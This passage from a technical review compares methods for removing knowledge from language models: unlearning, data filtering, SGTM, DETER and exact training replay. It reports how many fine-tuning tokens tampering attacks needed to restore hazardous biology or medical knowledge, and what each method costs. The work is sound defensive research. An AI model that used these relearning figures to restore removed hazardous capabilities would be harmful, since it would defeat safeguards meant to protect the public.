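Unlearning compares worst with the other routes when someone who has the model's weights trains it further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous biology papers behind WMDP's questions. Circuit breaking soon failed, but after 10,000 steps the filtered models still had less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

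The longer attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so a determined attacker with enough papers could go further. EleutherAI claims only that filtered models resist tampering, and hopes this is enough to stop people who have little data.

The other three studies measured how much fine-tuning a model needed before it predicted text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model did. The first column of numbers gives ratios from Rathi and Radford. The second column comes from Shilov and colleagues, and the third from Glarou and Jaggi.

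| Method | Medicine, 1.8B model (RMU = 1) | Biology, 254M model | Medicine, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 13M tokens | 0.15M tokens |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 85M to 92M tokens | 0.10M tokens |
| Token filtering, loss only | 3 | – | – |
| Token filtering, placeholders | 13 | – | 0.23M tokens |
| SGTM | – | 92M tokens | – |
| DETER | – | – | 2.09M tokens |

Rathi and Radford's main claim, that filtering is ten times as robust as unlearning, holds for token filtering with placeholders, but document filtering was only 1.5 times as robust. Relearning took 350 steps with SGTM and 50 with RMU, but it also took 350 with the strict document filter. SGTM therefore resisted relearning no better than strict filtering did, and its advantage over filtering is in handling missed data.

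RMU beats document filtering in the last column because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already trained on filtered data. DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, and its advantage was 3 times at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on, or the length of a few hundred research papers.

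Differences between the tests probably explain much of why one filtered model withstood attack for 305 million tokens and another for only 100,000. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common terms, while WMDP's questions require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions during a longer attack. DETER kept its lead over document filtering to the end, but token filtering caught up with DETER.

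Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using the same information when it appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the abstract that contained the answer, the models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination remained effective when the model was both fine-tuned and given a helpful abstract.

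### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to repeat a training run without selected examples and obtain exactly the parameters that the run would have produced if those examples had not contributed to any update. For each small batch in the original run, the developer must have logged the examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate, and the update to which the batch contributed. The developer also needs saved checkpoints that include the running averages of past gradients, and must use the same software and type of processor.

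To remove a set of documents, the developer finds the first step that used any of them, loads the last checkpoint saved before it, and reruns training from there with a blank in place of each removed document. The blank contributes nothing to the loss, but it keeps every other document in its original position. Deleting the documents without leaving blanks would produce a slightly different model, because the remaining documents would fall into different batches.

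Every parameter of a 2.8-billion-parameter model matched its counterpart from a separate run in which the removed examples had zero weight. The two runs shared much of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both equally. The log took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

The main cost is computation. If *m* removed examples are scattered at random through the run, the expected share of training to repeat is about

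$$\frac{m}{m+1},$$

even if there is a checkpoint immediately before the first of them. For one example, this is half the run. For sixty passages with the same false birthplace, it is 60/61, or about 98%. In the test with 2.8 billion parameters, removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, and the original training took 3,183. Replay saves substantial time only when the unwanted data entered late.

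X tested replay on a single processor, and only on additional training of existing models, so it could not remove anything from their earlier, unlogged pretraining. Even an exact replay may not change the model's behaviour. When X removed 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples, the model's scores on them barely changed, possibly because it had hardly learned those facts in training. If the search missed some of the false passages, replay trains the model on them again.

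### Choosing a route

| Route | What the developer needs | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The trained model and a forget set | Under an hour per attempt in tests on models of up to 7B parameters |
| Filtering | The corpus, before training | A full training run, plus under 1% for the filter in *Deep Ignorance* |
| SGTM | Labels and control of the training run | A full run, plus 5% to 6% |
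| DETER | The filtered corpus, some removed documents and control of the training run | A full run, plus one step in every 50 |
| Replay | A complete log, the remaining data and an early checkpoint | Up to the whole logged run again |

If the model hasn't been trained yet, the developer has to pay for a training run anyway, so filtering adds little cost. If the model is already trained, filtering, SGTM and DETER all require retraining from scratch. Only unlearning and replay can repair the existing model, and replay is possible only if the developer kept the log.

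Attribution methods need a trained model to trace, so a developer who uses them finds harmful documents too late to keep them out of that model's training data, but can filter them out of the next model's. The filtering studies avoided this problem by selecting text with word lists and classifiers. Rathi and Radford suggest that future filtering could use attribution, as do Chen and colleagues.

Selecting data by topic works for biology or medicine, but not for a false claim about Mandela's birthplace, because the model should still learn where he was really born. Once a search has found the false passages, leaving them out of training should work well, since the model can learn the right answer from the rest of the corpus. SGTM is less promising. Unlabelled Spanish tends to use the same weights as labelled Spanish, but an unlabelled false sentence might not use the same weights as labelled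 false ones, because it shares most of its words with true sentences. DETER's gradient ascent could also damage what the model learned from true sentences that resemble the false ones. None of these studies tested scattered false facts.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. This fits the fine-tuning experiments in which behaviours such as a liberal lean survived the removal of the most relevant documents. A false birthplace is precise knowledge, so if they are right, filtering should keep a model from learning it.

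Resistance to relearning also matters less for false facts. An attacker may want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but few people would fine-tune a model to restore a wrong birthplace. Ordinary fine-tuning might still bring the error back by accident, as it did with some hazardous knowledge. Without a replay log, a developer who finds the false passages after training can unlearn them from the current model and filter them out of the next corpus.
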